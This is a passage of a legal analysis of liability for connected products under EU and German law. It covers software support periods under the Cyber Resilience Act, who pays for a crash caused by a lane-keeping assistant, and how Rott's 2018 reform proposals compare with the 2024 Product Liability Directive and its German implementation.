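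The final text largely meets the first demand. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and five years is now the minimum unless the expected use is shorter. Manufacturers still have some discretion, because they may consider the support periods of competing products and of components they buy from others. They must state, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends. The maximum fine for breaching the main security requirements is 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than the vzbv wanted.

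Manufacturers' main argument against long support is its cost. Someone must maintain and test the software of every old model, even after a chip supplier has stopped supporting its own part. Buyers pay for this work through the price, even if they replace their devices early. In its 2022 proposal the Commission put the total cost of complying with the Act at up to 29 billion euros, about 2% of the turnover of the market concerned. That proposal capped support at five years, so the estimate does not show what twelve years would cost. But one update can serve every device of the same model, and manufacturers can reduce the cost in ways that a shop cannot, because they decide how many models to sell and which components to use.

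Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning of actively exploited security holes within 24 hours, even for products that were already on the market. The support period applies only to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027 and to older products that a business substantially modifies after that date.

Cars subject to the EU's type-approval rules are outside the Act. Their manufacturers must follow UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates, which also cover the time after production but do not set a minimum number of years. The dealer's duty under sales law therefore remains important for the owner of the connected car.

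### A washing machine with a hole in year six

A consumer buys a connected washing machine from a shop in January 2028. Machines of this type usually last twelve years. In 2033, the machine's sixth year, researchers find a security hole that lets attackers take control of it.

| Rule | Who owes an update in 2033? |
|---|---|
| Sale of Goods Directive, software supplied once | Probably the shop, which must get the manufacturer to deliver |
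| Sale of Goods Directive, continuous supply with no longer period agreed | Nobody, since the duty ended in January 2030 |
| Digital Content Directive | The provider of a separately acquired app, for that app only and if its update period is still running |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Nobody under its own rules on corrective action, because other EU law governs the machine's safety |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, if the support period properly reflects twelve years of use |
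| Rott's 2018 standard | The shop and, for a defect that threatens people, the manufacturer |

The buyer's claim against the shop depends on what consumers may reasonably expect in the sixth year. The machine's usual life supports the claim. A notice that support ends in January 2033 would weaken it but should not automatically defeat it. Under Article 7(5) of the Sale of Goods Directive, a seller can depart from what consumers may normally expect only if the buyer expressly and separately agrees, and a date on the box is not such an agreement. If the shop owes the update and bought the machine from an Italian manufacturer under the UN convention, the shop's right to redress from the manufacturer probably expired by early 2030.

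The manufacturer would have to explain why a five-year support period was appropriate for a machine that people use for twelve years, and pointing to the legal minimum would not be enough. But the Cyber Resilience Act relies on authorities and representative actions for enforcement, and gives the buyer no contractual claim to the update.

The safety rules for radio equipment apply to the machine because it has a wireless connection. If attackers could make it overheat, those rules would require the manufacturer to take corrective action. If the machine were recalled, the General Product Safety Regulation would also give the consumer a right to a remedy.

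The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each machine according to when it first reached the EU market. A machine on sale in January 2028 may have left the manufacturer for a wholesaler in November 2027, in which case its buyer would have no right to expect a support period under the Act. The buyer of an identical machine that reached the wholesaler a month later might be covered until 2040. Under Rott's standard, both buyers could ask the shop for an update until the end of the machine's usual life, although the shop would still need the manufacturer's help to provide it.

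## An accident caused by software: who pays

On a clear road, a connected car's lane-keeping assistant steers it into a barrier. The driver breaks an arm, the crash destroys a private camera worth 400 euros, and the same fault erases the photos and contacts stored in the car's system. The driver bought the car from an independent dealer. The manufacturer fitted it with driver-assistance software from a specialist supplier.

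Other road users hurt in a crash caused by software can claim against the car's keeper and the keeper's insurer, which may then seek redress from the manufacturer. The keeper's strict liability under German road traffic law does not cover harm to the driver, who therefore has to claim against the dealer, the manufacturer or the software supplier.

### Why the dealer rarely pays

The dealer delivered a defective car, but under section 280 of the German Civil Code the driver has a right to damages only if the dealer was also at fault. The law presumes fault, so the dealer must disprove it, which is usually easy. The courts have held since the 1960s that a retailer need not examine goods it merely passes on. It is at fault only if it had some reason for doubt, such as knowledge of earlier crashes involving the same assistant. The courts also do not attribute the manufacturer's carelessness to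 the dealer, because they do not regard the manufacturer as helping the dealer to perform the sales contract.

Rott concluded in 2018 that a mere seller would therefore regularly escape liability for the harm a defect causes. The 2019 directives do not govern damages, and Germany kept the fault requirement when it implemented them. This matters most for losses that contract law covers better than product liability does. Lost data and purely financial loss clearly count as damage under a contract.

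Rott proposed making the seller's liability strict, as it is in other member states and under the UN sales convention. It would be mandatory, so a dealer could not exclude it in standard terms or avoid it by choosing a foreign law. The dealer would then recover its costs from its supplier, and so on up the chain to the manufacturer.

The EU legislature had rejected a similar burden on retailers in product liability law. In *Skov and Bilka* (2006), the Court of Justice referred to the Commission's reasons from 1976. If suppliers were liable as producers are, they would all have to insure themselves, which would make products more expensive, and each claim could set off further claims up the supply chain. The ruling doesn't prevent Rott's reform, because the 1985 Product Liability Directive does not affect contract law, but the same economic objections apply. A dealer cannot inspect the assistant's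 code, so strict liability would do little to prevent the crash. The dealer would also bear the loss if the manufacturer became insolvent. The proposal is therefore more convincing for lost data and financial loss than for the broken arm, for which the driver can already claim against the manufacturer without proving fault.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive hardly changes the dealer's position. The dealer can still avoid liability as a producer by naming a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier, but now has a fixed deadline of one month to do so.

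### The manufacturer and the software supplier under the 1985 Directive

If the assistant's software is defective, the car manufacturer and the software supplier are both liable, and the driver can claim the full amount from either.

An app that the owner adds later is a separate product, and the car manufacturer is not liable for the app itself. But Rott argued that the car is defective if it is not protected against interference by outside software as well as the state of science and technology allows.

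A car containing software was clearly a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was one too. Some compared it to the information in a book or excluded it because the 1985 Directive covers only "movables". Rott replied that it makes no difference to a driver whether the brakes fail because of bad metal or bad code. Downloaded software also ends up on a physical device, so the method of delivery should not matter. On this view, an update is also a product, and a business cannot escape liability by supplying it free of charge.

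Software that stays on a service provider's computers was harder to treat as a product. Rott relied on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a Danish hospital had made a donor kidney unusable by flushing it with a defective fluid. The Court of Justice treated the fluid as a product although the patient never possessed it. By analogy, the producer of remotely operated software would be liable, but a firm that merely used the software would not. The victim would still have to show that the software was faulty and that the firm had not simply misused it.

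Rott therefore proposed a parallel strict liability for digital services. The victim could claim against the service provider, which could seek redress from the producer if the software was to blame. He suggested limiting this liability to software to avoid a deadlock over liability for services in general, which the Commission had proposed in 1990 before withdrawing the proposal in 1994.

Under the 1985 rules, the driver can recover for the broken arm, including pain and suffering under German law. The camera falls below the 500-euro threshold for property damage, but the driver can claim for it under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, the general tort provision, which has no threshold. Rott concluded that the threshold did not keep small claims out of court. Germany also deducted the 500 euros from larger claims, so someone with 510 euros of damage received 10 euros under the product liability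 rules.

The claim for the erased photos is less certain. Rott reasoned that if software is a "movable", the consumer's data should be protected property. In tort law, the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe treated the destruction of stored data as damage to property in 1995, but other courts disagreed because data are not physical things. Courts also expect users to make backups, and in 2010 the Higher Regional Court of Koblenz held a claimant two thirds responsible. Product liability law does not cover the damage to the car itself, so the driver must use the buyer's rights against the dealer for that loss.

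### Proving that the software was defective

German courts accept that the assistant was defective and caused the harm only when this is so probable that no reasonable doubt remains. Rott argued, by analogy with the sales-law case *Faber*, that the driver need only show that the software caused the harm, not find the programming error. That can still be difficult when the car exchanges data with several other systems.

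He preferred to make the producer prove that a digital product was safe when it entered the market. He took this from the Commission's draft of the Digital Content Directive, which placed the burden of proof on the supplier without any time limit because software does not wear out. The final directive weakened this rule by limiting it, for software supplied once, to faults that appear within a year. The draft also concerned a supplier's duty to its own customer, whereas a producer is liable to anyone its product injures. Still, his solution would place the burden on the manufacturer, which has the source code and test results that the driver lacks.

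If the EU would not reverse the burden of proof, Rott wanted Germany to lower the standard of proof to "more likely than not", as in English civil law. He relied on *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link, and the Court of Justice allowed national courts to rely on serious, clear and consistent circumstantial evidence. It also held that a rule accepting only conclusive medical proof would undermine the 1985 Directive. Rott inferred that national law must ease the burden for complex digital products too. But the judgment rules out only proof requirements that make claims excessively difficult, and does not prescribe the English standard.

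He also wanted producers to keep records of what their systems do, and to face a reversed burden of proof if they did not. Germany already had precedents. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice reversed the burden of proof against a firm that had installed a backup program without checking that it worked. Since 2017, German law has required cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. This rule does not cover ordinary lane-keeping assistants.

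The IT lawyer Gerald Spindler objected that such a duty was unnecessary for standard software, because an expert can examine another copy. This is a fair point about the code, but another copy does not contain the sensor data from just before the crash. Rott's proposal is strongest for such data, which only the manufacturer can record.

### Watching the product after the sale

German tort law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after the sale, but the 1985 Directive contains no equivalent duty. The Federal Court of Justice extended the German duty to other firms' accessories in its *Honda* judgment of 1986, which concerned a motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. A manufacturer must watch the market for accessories in common use and test them itself if there is specific reason to fear that using them with its product is dangerous.

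Rott argued that if a car manufacturer lets outside apps connect to its system, it must watch for dangerous interactions, though it is not responsible for an app that is itself faulty. He rejected the idea that manufacturers could avoid this duty by telling customers that they use unauthorised software at their own risk.

If the manufacturer ignored reports that the lane-keeping assistant misread road markings, the driver could claim damages for the failure to warn. But the driver would have to prove that publications or other users' experiences had given the manufacturer reason to act. Rott accepted this burden because the company is not the only one with access to the evidence. The burden is heavier than for a design or manufacturing defect, where the courts presume the manufacturer's breach of duty and fault once the victim proves the defect.

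### When several firms might be responsible

Suppose the owner had installed a third-party app that sends steering data to the assistant. After the crash, an expert concludes that either the app or the car's own software was defective, but cannot say which. Under the law Rott described, neither firm pays.

Section 830 of the Civil Code helps only a driver who can prove that both programs were defective but not which one caused the crash. Both producers are then jointly liable.

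Rott considered making all potential wrongdoers jointly liable and leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. He suggested limiting this liability to firms whose components are designed to work together, or to manufacturers and the service providers they authorise. The nearest precedent was American market-share liability, under which each maker of an interchangeable product pays according to its share of sales. He called the idea a paradigm shift and recommended it only if making proof easier and imposing documentation duties were not enough.

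His caution was justified, because joint liability would make a firm pay for harm it may not have caused. Joint liability is easier to defend when the firms designed their products as a single system and can agree in advance how to share the cost. The app in this example might not be part of such a system if the car manufacturer never planned for it.

### Systems that learn

A lane-keeping assistant might adapt to its driver's habits and learn to cut corners. The manufacturer could then argue that the car was safe when it left the factory. Rott answered that the defect was there from the start, because the manufacturer had sold a system capable of learning dangerous behaviour. The manufacturer must also prevent the system from learning from foreseeable misuse or from the mistakes of other firms' products, but is not responsible if the user misuses the system unforeseeably.

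Wendt and Oberländer, whom Rott cites, argued that manufacturers are liable in tort only for errors they can prevent, and therefore not for learning they could not foresee. Rott replied that selling a system whose learning the manufacturer cannot control is itself a breach of duty.

Their position follows the usual rule of fault, that nobody has to prevent what they could not foresee. But it could reward a manufacturer for knowing little about its own system. Rott avoids this by considering the decision to sell the system. Taken literally, however, his argument would make selling almost any adaptive system a breach of duty, since no manufacturer can predict everything such a system will learn. A more workable test would be whether the manufacturer set safe limits. It may be unable to predict how an assistant will adapt to each driver, but it can stop the assistant from ever steering across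 a solid line.

The 2024 Directive comes close to Rott's view. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The Directive also keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict it. Rott had argued that this defence does not cover immature products whose effects their makers cannot assess.

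### What the 2024 Directive adopted

The table compares Rott's 2018 demands on product liability with the 2024 Directive.

| Subject | Rott's demand in 2018 | 2024 Directive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Name it expressly as a product, however delivered | Software is a product, including when used through the cloud; non-commercial open-source software is excluded | Adopted |
| Services | Parallel strict liability for digital services | Covers only digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions | Partly adopted |
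| Proof | Producer must disprove the defect; otherwise a lower standard of proof and documentation duties | Victim keeps the burden, with disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions | Partly adopted |
| Data | Protect the consumer's data expressly | Covers destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes | Adopted |
| 500-euro threshold | Abolish | Abolished | Adopted |
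| 85-million-euro cap | Abolish | No cap allowed | Adopted |
| Ten-year limit | Extend considerably, for example to 30 years, at least in the fields most affected | Ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear | Partly adopted |
| Insurance | Make it compulsory for producers | No such duty | Not adopted |

Under the new rules, the driver can claim compensation from the manufacturer for the injured arm, the camera and the lost data. The software supplier is liable too if its component made the car defective. If the driver can restore the photos from a backup at no cost, there may be no financial loss to compensate. The driver may also receive less if a careful driver would have taken over the steering in time.

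Clemens Danda writes in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, that the limits of liability for data are unclear. The Directive mainly mentions the deletion of files such as pictures and videos, but its wording could also cover digital assets with a market value. Danda warns against expanding liability without limit and discouraging innovation. This concern is stronger for large financial losses than for the loss of the driver's photos.

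Proof becomes considerably easier. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, and an assistant that steers into a barrier on a clear road probably meets that test. If the driver presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the driver need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

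This resembles Rott's fallback more than his main demand. The lower standard applies only in difficult cases, and a duty to disclose records helps little if the manufacturer never made any. According to Danda, the contributors to Ebers and colleagues largely agree that the new rules on disclosure and proof create new uncertainties.

Having several possible wrongdoers is now less of a problem for the driver, but it remains one. The car manufacturer is liable for built-in software and for connected services that it supplies or authorises, so the driver need not find out which of them failed. If an independent app may have caused the accident, the driver must still establish a claim against at least one firm. When the app and the car are equally suspect, a court may not consider a defect in either likely. Rott's reversal of the burden of proof would have required each producer to show that its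 own software was safe.

The lack of a duty to insure matters when a producer cannot pay. Rott's example was Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that sold breast implants made with industrial silicone to about 300,000 women worldwide and became insolvent in 2011. French law required insurance, but the insurer compensated only patients living in France. Rott argued that most producers already had cover, so a general duty would mainly affect those that saved money by not insuring. A large car manufacturer can probably pay for the broken arm without insurance, so the lack of a duty matters more when a small company sells its app directly to drivers.

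Rott did not expect the ten-year limit to cause problems for digital products, because they change quickly. Cars are an exception, since many stay on the road longer. If the assistant fails in the car's eleventh year, the driver has no claim under the Directive for a broken arm and must rely on tort law.

### Harm from a missing update

Under the 1985 Directive, a producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. This defence would often succeed if a car was secure at first and became vulnerable as methods of attack improved.

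Article 11(2) of the 2024 Directive removes the defence if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe, provided that the update is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another firm. If it leaves a known security hole open and hackers use the hole to take over a car's steering, the manufacturer is liable to the injured driver, and the hackers' involvement does not reduce the amount it owes. It is not liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one in time and the owner failed to install it.

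The 2024 Directive, like its predecessor, creates no duty to supply updates, as its recitals state. Manufacturers still have a reason to fix security holes that could lead to injury, because they could be held liable. They have much less reason to fix a hole that only lets strangers read data, because the Directive covers the destruction and corruption of data but not their disclosure.

### Germany in December 2026

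Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive. Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October on the German government's bill. The governing coalition reported in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the Bundestag had passed it that week. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December and allow consumers to claim for lost data.

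Austria is further behind. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Product liability claims usually follow the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. Until Austria puts the Directive into national law, a driver living there cannot use it directly against a private manufacturer.

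The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A car that the manufacturer delivered to a dealer in November 2026 therefore remains under the old rules, even if a consumer buys it the following spring. Its driver would have to claim for the 400-euro camera in tort and could still face a dispute over whether the lost photos count as property.

The case is harder if the manufacturer sends this car a faulty update in 2027. Because the 2024 Directive treats software as a product, the driver could argue that the update reached the market after the cut-off date and falls under the new rules, even though the car does not.
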